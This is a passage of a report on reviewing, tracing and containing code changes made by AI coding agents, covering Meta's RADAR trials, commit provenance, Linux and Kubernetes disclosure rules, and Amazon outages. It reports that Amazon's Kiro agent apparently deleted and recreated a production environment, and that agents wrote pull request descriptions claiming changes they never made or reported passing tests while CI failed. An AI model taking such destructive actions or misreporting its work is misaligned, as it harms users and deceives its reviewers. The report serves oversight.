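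Meta also loosened one risk threshold, from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues say that safety did not suffer, but their safety figures combine all the diffs RADAR reviewed. The combined figures could hide problems with the newly eligible diffs, which were riskier by Meta's own measure.

RADAR seems to save time. Adams and colleagues report that median review time was 35% lower than for diffs reviewed by people. They also report that the median time to close a diff fell by "over 330%", but a time cannot fall by more than 100%. They may mean that diffs reviewed by people took more than three or four times as long to close.

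### An extra reviewer for the riskiest changes

Time saved reviewing safe changes is most useful if reviewers spend it on risky ones. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, tested whether giving risky changes more attention helps. For five weeks, Meta took the 5% of diffs with the highest risk scores (15,794 diffs) and randomly assigned about half to a new procedure and the rest to ordinary review. Under the new procedure, the system added a warning and a recommended reviewer to each diff. Authors who tried to merge without resolving the warning saw a prompt for a reason, but could still go ahead.

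| Outcome | Change compared with ordinary review |
|---|---|
| Final version scored below the high-risk threshold | 9.56% more diffs |
| Author abandoned the diff | 13.09% more diffs |
| Reviewers' comments | 6.18% more |
| Versions of the diff | 4.89% more |
| Time from publication to merge | 0.45% longer |

These are relative changes, so the first row does not mean that an extra 9.56 diffs out of every 100 fell below the threshold. Because Meta assigned the diffs at random, the procedure almost certainly caused the differences. It is less clear whether the procedure prevented any bugs. An author could avoid the extra reviewer by reworking the diff until its score fell, but a lower score is only a model's prediction. Some of the abandoned diffs may have been dangerous, and others useful. Paraspatki and colleagues did not report whether the procedure reduced incidents.

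After engineers complained that the recommended reviewers often did not know the code well enough, Meta built a recommender that gave more weight to recent work on the same files and with the same author, and compared it with the old one on 5,372 diffs. The people it picked wrote 9.94% more comments and accepted 7.77% more diffs, but the number of diffs that ended below the risk threshold did not change significantly. Neither trial looked at agents' changes separately.

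### Should a person review every change?

The main argument for reviewing every change is that small edits can do unexpected damage, as the one-line change to `month_bounds` did. A risk model also misses some dangerous changes. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the model flags 10% of diffs and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged diff would be about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, but 40% of the harmful diffs would still go unflagged.

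There is some evidence that reviewing more changes reduces defects. Farrag cites a 2014 study by McIntosh and others in which code had more defects after release when a smaller share of its changes had been reviewed. The study covered only changes made by people, and because it was observational, the well-reviewed code may have had fewer defects for other reasons. Reviewers also learn about code they did not write. Adams and colleagues think Meta currently loses little of this knowledge by using RADAR, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review, but they warn that this could change as RADAR handles more.

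The argument for reviewing by risk starts with reviewers' limited time. Requiring a person to approve every change doesn't ensure that anyone reads the code. At the company He and colleagues studied, reviewers responded to a doubled workload mainly by approving more changes without comment. Some of them may have read the code carefully first, but they had less time for each change, and the changes were getting longer. Meta's trial showed that a company can direct more attention to its riskiest changes with almost no delay.

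The evidence supports giving risky changes more review. It is much weaker on whether changes that look safe can go without human review, because none of these studies compared human and automated review on similar low-risk changes. Meta could test this by sending human reviewers a random sample of the changes that RADAR would have merged, then comparing later incidents and repairs between the two groups. The sample would have to be large because incidents are rare among these changes.

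Meta's approach would also be hard for a small open-source project to copy. Meta has extensive automated tests and a long record of incidents to train a risk model on, and it releases changes gradually and can reverse them quickly. A project with two maintainers has far fewer changes to read, but it would have to judge their risk by simpler means, such as which files they touch. Such a rule might well have classified the edit to `month_bounds` as safe.

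## What record shows who asked for, wrote and approved a change?

Suppose the shop installed the agent's first fix to the month filter in May, and in June its accountant asks why the April report runs to 1 May. To explain the mistake, an investigator has to trace the installed version back to the commit that changed the dates, then to the pull request, the agent's run and the original issue. GitHub stores most of these records, but in several places, and it keeps some of them for only a few months.

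### What an investigator needs

For a Copilot run, the investigator would look in these places:

| Evidence | Where to look | Who can alter it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | issue or comment thread | its writer and people with write access, though GitHub shows earlier versions | until someone deletes it |
| Text the agent read | session log, issue, files in the repository | the issue can change after the run | as for each source |
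| Model and settings | instruction and setup files, and the run's log if it names the model | people with write access can change the files, but Git keeps old versions | files last as long as the repository |
| Commands the agent ran | session log | GitHub stores it outside the repository, so no commit can change it | the commit carries a permanent link |
| Test results | session log for the agent's tests, GitHub Actions for CI | people with write access can delete CI logs | 90 days for CI logs, by default |
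| Edits | commits | people who may rewrite the branch's history | as long as the repository |
| Approver | pull request, organisation's audit log | members cannot edit the audit log | 180 days for most audit log entries |
| Released version | package registry, signed release record | people with publishing credentials can add versions | depends on the registry |

The commits are the strongest evidence here. Git computes each commit's ID from its files, message, author and earlier commits, so changing any of these produces a different ID. Someone with enough permission could still replace the branch's history, but a colleague with an older copy would see that the IDs no longer match.

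The issue is weaker evidence of what the agent knew. Copilot never received the colleague's late warning about `month_bounds`, but the warning appears directly under the bug report, so an investigator who did not compare the times would conclude that Copilot had ignored it.

The session log can settle such questions. GitHub's *Manage and track agents* says the log shows Copilot's internal reasoning and the tools it used to understand the repository, make changes and test them. According to GitHub's *More visibility into Copilot coding agent sessions* (2026), the log has also included the output of the project's own setup steps since March 2026. The commands and their output are better evidence than the reasoning, which is itself text the model generated and may not explain why it made an edit.

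A permanent link is useful only while the log behind it exists, so a company that may need the log years later should keep its own copy. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes how an enterprise can fetch prompts, responses and tool calls through an API or have GitHub send them to the enterprise's own logging system. The copies may contain private code or customer data that the agent read, so the company has to restrict who can open them.

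With Claude Code GitHub Actions, the agent's log is part of the workflow run, so by default it is deleted with the CI logs. If the accountant had asked in September about a change merged in May, the comment thread and commits would remain, but the log of the commands the agent ran would probably be gone. It is also easy to lose track of which model the agent used. The example workflow earlier in this report does not name one, so it uses Anthropic's default model that day.

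The project needs a signed release record to connect the shop's copy with a commit. The release software creates this record when it builds a version. The record contains a hash (a fingerprint computed from the released file) and identifies the repository, commit and workflow run that produced the file. If the hash of the shop's copy matches, the investigator knows which commit to examine, but not whether anyone reviewed it. Someone with a stolen publishing token, as in the Cline incident, may also be able to publish a package without a record, so the records protect only users who check for them.

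### How a commit marks its author

A Copilot commit for the sales program could look like this, with the address of the log left out:

```text
Author: Copilot

Fix the month filter

Include sales made on the last day of the month.

Co-authored-by: Sales Maintainer <maintainer@example.com>
Agent-Logs-Url: <link to the session log>
```

Git stores the author separately from the message. The last two lines are trailers, which are labelled lines at the end of a commit message that programs can read. GitHub introduced the second trailer in March 2026 so that people reviewing or later auditing a change could look up why Copilot made it, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026).

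The names on a commit prove little by themselves, because anyone can set Git to write any name. A signature is harder to fake because it requires a private key. Copilot's commits are signed and appear as "Verified", according to GitHub's *Track Copilot sessions*. The signature is good evidence that the commit came from Copilot's agent, but it doesn't show that the maintainer, who is listed as co-author, read the code.

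Claude Code normally does the reverse, listing the developer as the author and the agent in a trailer such as `Co-authored-by: Claude <noreply@anthropic.com>`. "Co-author" can therefore mean either the person who asked for the code or the AI that wrote it, so anyone searching a project's history has to know which tool made the commit. Squashing a pull request can remove these author and co-author entries from the main branch, although GitHub's page for the pull request still lists the original commits.

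### Agent work under a person's name

When an agent runs on a developer's own machine, it edits her files and she commits the result. Git records the name in her settings as the author, even if the agent wrote the code. If she signs her commits, her signature also covers the agent's work, and GitHub marks the commit "Verified". Unless she or the tool adds a label, the commit looks like one she wrote by hand, so a count of AI-written commits can give only a minimum.

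The project may not have the session log either. Microsoft's editor VS Code can copy agent sessions to GitHub, but the copies are private to the developer unless she shares them, according to *Sync Copilot sessions to GitHub*. With syncing off, the log stays on her machine. *Save, sync, and query session history* adds that she can exclude particular repositories and that her organisation can disable syncing. GitHub's streaming service also covers agents in VS Code and several other editors, so an employer can collect sessions that its developers have not shared. An open-source project does not control its volunteers' machines, so it has to ask them whether they used AI.

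### What large open-source projects require

When version 7.0 of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, came out in 2026, the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* document asked contributors to add a trailer with the agent and model version, in the form `Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION`. The kernel's developers later dropped this request.

Some developers objected that naming the model in the trailer gave AI companies free advertising. In July Christian Brauner proposed shortening the trailer to `Assisted-by: LLM`. Corbet (2026), in *coding-assistants*, put the proposal to other maintainers and noted that at least one was already removing the trailers before accepting patches. The shorter form came into use, but it omits the model name, which could help an investigator. A developer pointed out in the Linux kernel mailing list's *coding-assistants* discussion that if one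 model turned out to be prone to a particular type of security fault, the project could use the model names to find the commits it had assisted, though the developer could not say whether this would ever prove useful.

In October the kernel's maintainers agreed to drop the trailer. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that only 1,884 of 18,533 changes in the 7.3 development cycle carried it, or about 10%, and that the true share of AI-assisted work was believed to be much higher. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* says that many contributors did not know about the rule and others deliberately ignored it. Reviewers could therefore infer very little from a missing label. Maintainers could not enforce the rule, since a contributor could deny using AI and nobody could prove otherwise.

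Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, argued for keeping some rule on disclosing AI use. He thought honest contributors would then know what the project expects, even if others cheat. He also worried that without a rule, people would object when a maintainer asked about AI use. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied that the project should expect people to understand their code, whatever tools they use.

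One case suggests that labelling a patch as AI-written can affect how carefully people review it. In late 2025 kernel maintainer Sasha Levin faced criticism for not disclosing that a language model had written an entire patch, according to a Tom's Hardware article republished by SoylentNews. The patch slowed the kernel, and reviewers and testers missed the problem. Torvalds said the patch had not been properly reviewed, partly because nobody had labelled it as AI-written. Levin later proposed the change that removed the labelling rule.

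By 5 November 2026, the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* no longer asked for the trailer. An agent still must not add a `Signed-off-by` line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. A person has to add that line, review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. At their October meeting, the maintainers suggested that contributors explain how they made a patch in its cover letter, the message that introduces a set of changes.

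Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, still requires contributors to disclose AI use, but in the pull request description rather than in commits. Its *Open source maintainership in the age of AI* (2026) asks for a sentence there and forbids naming an AI as co-author or in an "assisted-by" trailer. Contributors must sign a licence agreement, which an AI cannot do, and the project's software now checks that co-authors have signed it too, according to *Updates to the AI usage policy*.

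A contributor can accidentally break Kubernetes' rule against listing an AI tool as a co-author. The documentation of Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project, warns people not to click GitHub's "Commit suggestion" button on edits from its AI reviewer, because the click adds the reviewer as a co-author and the licence check then fails. The *AI contribution policy* of KubeVirt, a related project for running virtual machines, recommends a trailer but also accepts the co-author line that Kubernetes rejects.

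Kubernetes' choice solves its licensing problem but keeps the disclosure out of the Git history, so someone with only a copy of the repository cannot tell which changes involved AI.

### When the description does not match the change

A pull request's description is also part of the record, and many reviewers read it before the code. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compares descriptions with code in 23,247 closed pull requests that agents had written by mid-2025, drawn from AIDev's curated subset.

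A program scored each pull request. 40% of the score depended on whether the types of file mentioned in the description had changed, 30% on the length of the description relative to the size of the change, and 30% on how well the description's wording fit the type of task. The program flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%, as serious mismatches.

That figure is probably too low. Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand, and their reported accuracy figures imply that the program caught 23 of the 42 serious mismatches in that sample and wrongly flagged 8 other pull requests.

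Gong and colleagues then classified 432 partial or serious mismatches by hand. The description claimed changes that the agent had not made in 45.4% of them, left out significant changes in another 22.0%, and had generic or unfinished text in 18.8%. These percentages are shares of the classified mismatches, not of all agents' descriptions.

Rates differed widely between agents:

| Agent | Pull requests | Flagged as serious mismatches |
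|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 2,675 | 8.7% |
| Cursor | 682 | 4.5% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 0.9% |
| Codex | 16,779 | 0.8% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 0.4% |

Copilot's rate may be largely due to its early draft pull requests, since a failed run can leave a description of planned work with no changes. In 74.0% of Copilot's classified mismatches, the description included changes that Copilot had not made. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the change is not empty and to look for leftover phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

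Projects merged 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Gong and colleagues found that the difference remained after they adjusted for the agent, task type and size of the change, and suggest that poor descriptions undermine reviewers' trust. But a maintainer would refuse an empty pull request even if the agent described it well, so the description may not have caused the refusal. The projects still merged 115 flagged pull requests, about 0.5% of the sample.

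An accurate but incomplete description may be harder to catch. "Include sales on the last day of the month" would have been a true summary of the agent's first fix to the sales program, and the scoring program would probably not have flagged it. A reviewer who looked only for that behaviour would have found it and missed the change to the report heading. It is safer to list the changed functions and ask why each one had to change. An agent's claim that all tests pass is worth checking against the CI record, because Copilot has reported passing tests while CI was still failing.

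### Who answers for the change?

The companies that sell coding agents make their customers responsible for the code. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), an analysis of terms of service, found that several providers give users rights to the output but make them responsible for its use. It reports that GitHub's Copilot terms make users fully responsible for suggestions, including ensuring that they do not break the law or infringe others' rights. Replit, which sells an online coding service, warns that its AI's code may be wrong or incomplete and accepts no liability for its accuracy.

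*Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) found the same pattern in generative AI services more broadly. All the terms it examined made users solely responsible for making sure outputs met the provider's requirements, but none explained how users could control the outputs of a model they could use only through the provider.

These terms divide responsibility between a provider and its customer, but leave open who inside a company should have caught a mistake: the person who assigned the task, the reviewer or the manager who decided no review was necessary. The kernel's rule is clearer because it makes the person who submits a patch responsible for it. Even so, it has not stopped careless patches from reaching reviewers. Lorenzo Stoakes gave up some of his kernel review duties in November 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* quotes his estimate that about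 half of what he saw was poor AI-generated work.

An agent can now approve a change. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) examines Cursor, whose terms make users responsible for evaluating its suggestions. Cursor also sells a product that evaluates pull requests against criteria the user sets once and records the result as an approval. The paper finds no legal contradiction, because on an ordinary reading of the contract a customer who delegates the evaluation remains responsible for it. But an investigator who finds an approval can no longer assume that a person looked at the change, and also needs to know who set the criteria and what they were at the time of the approval.

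Companies often require someone other than the author to approve a change, and auditors check the records for this. If the sales program's maintainer assigns an issue to Copilot and approves the result, the record shows Copilot as the author and her as the approver. That would satisfy a rule that only compares the two names, although no second person judged the change. A company that wants a second person to judge each change has to count whoever assigned the task as an author too.

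## What limits the damage when a faulty change reaches production?

Suppose the sales program has become a website that thousands of shops use, and an agent has written a faulty change for it. The harm depends partly on how changes reach production, the running system that customers rely on. Branch protection may block the merge, and separate credentials can keep the agent from changing production directly. If the fault still gets through, a gradual release limits how many customers receive it at first, while monitoring and rollback limit how long it affects them.

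### Rules on the main branch

Branch protection rules for a main branch usually require a pull request, at least one approval and passing results on certain CI checks, whether a person or an agent wrote the change.

Listing the required checks by name is important because a pull request can show no failed tests when none ran, as with Claude's commits under GitHub's default token. If a required check never runs, GitHub keeps waiting for its result, and someone has to find out why. However, when a job's `if` condition is false, GitHub skips the job and reports success, so a mistake in the condition can let an untested change through.

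Approvals can also go out of date. The maintainer might approve the month filter and then ask the agent to correct a spelling mistake. If the agent's next commit also changes `month_bounds`, her earlier approval still counts by default. A project can have GitHub discard approvals whenever new commits arrive, but then someone has to review the pull request again after every small correction. The project can also require approval from a named owner for certain files, such as those that define CI jobs and releases.

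Administrators can bypass these rules by default. An agent that runs on an administrator's computer with her credentials may be able to do the same, so a project that uses agents this way should apply the rules to administrators too.

### Who can change production

Merging a change updates the repository. A separate deployment job then copies the new version to the servers, which requires credentials. In a safe setup, the agent can propose code but only the deployment job can use those credentials. GitHub can withhold them from a job unless it runs from the main branch and a named person has approved it. The jobs also have to be properly isolated from each other, as the Cline incident showed.

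Credentials can be limited to the permissions a job needs. For example, a job that replaces a website's code does not need permission to delete its database. Cloud companies let their customers define roles, which are sets of permissions that a person or program takes on for a task. An agent that an engineer starts on her own machine often works with her role, so if she can delete a production server, the agent can too. Branch protection would not prevent this, because the agent can delete a server by running a command, without committing any code.

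### Releasing to 1% of traffic first

In a gradual release, most requests still go to the old version while a small share goes to the new one. Suppose the website handles 1,000 requests a second and the agent's change makes 2% of them fail. The team finds the bug after ten minutes and immediately sends all traffic back to the old version:

| | Released to 1% of traffic | Released to all traffic |
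|---|---|---|
| Requests to the new version, per second | 10 | 1,000 |
| Requests to the new version in ten minutes | 6,000 | 600,000 |
| Failed requests | 120 | 12,000 |

A rollback, or return to the old version, can be quick during a gradual release because the old version is still running. If the rollback took another five minutes, the totals would rise to 180 and 18,000. Some teams also put new code behind a feature flag, a setting that turns the code off without a new deployment.

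The ten-minute figure depends on someone, or an automatic alarm, comparing the two versions. Suppose 0.1% of requests fail even without the bug. With the new version on 1% of traffic, the website's overall failure rate rises only from 0.1% to 0.12%, which could easily pass for normal variation. The new version's own failure rate is 2.1%, which is hard to miss.

Rarer bugs are harder to catch this way. If a bug makes 0.02% of requests fail, it causes about one failure in ten minutes at 1% of traffic. The old version would have about six failures in the same number of requests, and any count from two to eleven would be normal. The team would probably continue the release, and at full traffic the bug would make about 120 requests fail every ten minutes.

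If the team kept the new version at 1% for a full day, it would see about 1,037 failures instead of the expected 864, a clear difference. But this would also delay every good change by a day. A team that merges many agents' changes daily would have to release them in batches and, when a batch failed, work out which change was responsible.

### Faults that gradual release does not contain

Suppose the agent adds a button that deletes a shop's old sales, but the command it writes leaves out the condition that selects the shop. Both versions of the website use the same database, so the first owner to press the button in the new version deletes every shop's old sales, including those of the 99% of shops still on the old version. A rollback restores the old code but not the deleted sales, so the team needs a backup. If the last backup is from midnight, any old sales or corrections that shops have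 entered since then are lost.

Several other kinds of fault also get past a gradual release:

| Fault | Why a small release doesn't contain it | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| The new version stores data in a new format | the old version may be unable to read it after a rollback | first release a version that can read both formats |
| The program gives wrong answers without an error, like the April report heading | monitoring counts the requests as successful | checks on the results, and a way for customers to report mistakes |
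| The program charges customers twice or sends private data to the wrong person | a rollback cannot undo the payment or recall the message | limits on such actions, and trials with test accounts |
| The fault appears only under heavy traffic or on certain dates | the conditions may not occur during the trial | tests that simulate those conditions |
| The change deletes or reconfigures shared servers | it affects all the traffic that uses them | narrow roles, and separate systems for different regions |

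The best way to protect data and shared servers is to prevent the harmful action. A database account without permission to delete sales records would have stopped the faulty button from deleting them, though the team would then need another way to delete old records. A safer button might hide the records for 30 days before a separate job removes them.

### Amazon's outage in December 2025

Amazon and the Financial Times have publicly disputed whether AI tools caused some of Amazon's outages. Neither the news reports nor Amazon's replies show that a repository comment started any of these agents, so the case is relevant only to access and approval.

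In December 2025 an outage interrupted Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, use to track their spending. An engineer had been using Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the outage lasted 13 hours, citing four people familiar with the matter. The sources said that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the system the service ran on. A senior AWS employee said the engineers had let the agent work without human intervention.

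Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

These accounts are compatible, since Kiro could have chosen to delete the environment and the role could have wrongly allowed it. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion in its statement. A record of the commands Kiro ran would probably settle the matter, but Amazon did not include one in its reply.

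According to The Decoder, Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence" because the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. A person with that role could have deleted the environment too, but the agent's choice could still have been part of the cause, because an engineer who knew the system might have tried a smaller repair first. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but outsiders cannot check this without its incident records.

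On either account, the engineer's role was too broad. A role without permission to delete the environment would have blocked the command regardless of Kiro's settings. Kiro's requests for authorisation were a weaker safeguard, since users can configure which actions it may take.

Amazon then introduced mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for agents. If the review covers only an engineer's access, her agent could then run a command that deletes something without anyone else having reviewed it. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally should not be able to run commands in production, with or without AI.

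The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that this outage had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened in another part of the company. Amazon therefore left open whether AI had contributed.

### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. One lasted six hours and kept customers from checking out or seeing prices. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* gives reported losses of 120,000 orders from an outage on 2 March and 6.3 million from another on 5 March. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *‘Proceed with caution’* that Amazon attributed the early March outage to "a software code deployment".

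The Financial Times obtained an internal briefing that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning their effects spread widely. The briefing listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the causes. According to The Decoder, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted code changes.

Roytburg reports that the newspaper saw two versions of the briefing, and that someone had removed the reference to AI before staff met to discuss it. Amazon may have wanted to hide an embarrassing finding, or someone may have corrected a mistake in a draft. The deletion alone is weak evidence for either explanation.

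Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident involving AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon described the cause as "unrelated to AI", which is hard to accept if the engineer would have acted differently without the advice. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI, and said the Financial Times had corrected some of its claims.

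There is better evidence that Amazon tightened its rules for critical systems. In an internal note, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the shopping site's infrastructure, promised "controlled friction" in changes to the most important parts of the site, according to CNBC reporting cited by Roytburg. Canadian Occupational Safety describes a reported 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems, with extra approvals, more documentation and automated reliability checks. As described, these rules depend on which system a change affects, so Amazon could have imposed them on everyone and still truthfully denied having a special approval rule for AI.

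Rules based on the affected system have an advantage over rules for AI-written code. A rule for AI-written code would not have covered the change the engineer made on the AI tool's advice, because a person made it. It would also depend on engineers disclosing their use of AI, and the Linux kernel's maintainers found they could not enforce disclosure. A rule for every change to the checkout system avoids both problems, but it also slows down changes that didn't involve AI.

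Amazon acknowledged that its systems had allowed the engineer's mistake "to have broader impact than it should have". Quinn (2026), a frequent critic of AWS, largely agrees in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, though he is harsher. He argues that Amazon lacked the safeguards to keep one person acting on bad information from causing a wide outage. The public accounts leave out whether the change went to a small share of traffic first.

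### Amazon's October 2026 guideline

Amazon revised its role guideline for software engineers in October. The memo introducing it, published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), recommends judging engineers by the long-term results of their work. It relies on engineers' "strong ownership" to avoid the harm that poor measures can cause. The memo does not define good practice with AI because its writers expected any definition to look outdated within a year.

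The memo calls the amount of AI use and the numbers of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" measures of performance. TechRadar's *Amazon warns engineers just using more AI doesn't make them more productive* mentions no approval or review rule in its account of the memo. The guideline is therefore poor evidence on whether Amazon requires senior approval for AI-assisted changes. It describes what the company expects of engineers, and a rule about releases would more likely be in the procedures for a particular system.

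The guideline could still affect how agents use their access to production. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* reports that some employees ran AI tools unnecessarily to raise their usage scores, and that they used MeshClaw, an internal agent that can deploy code. The memo warns against using such scores as targets, and engineers who don't need to raise their scores have less reason to give an agent unnecessary work.
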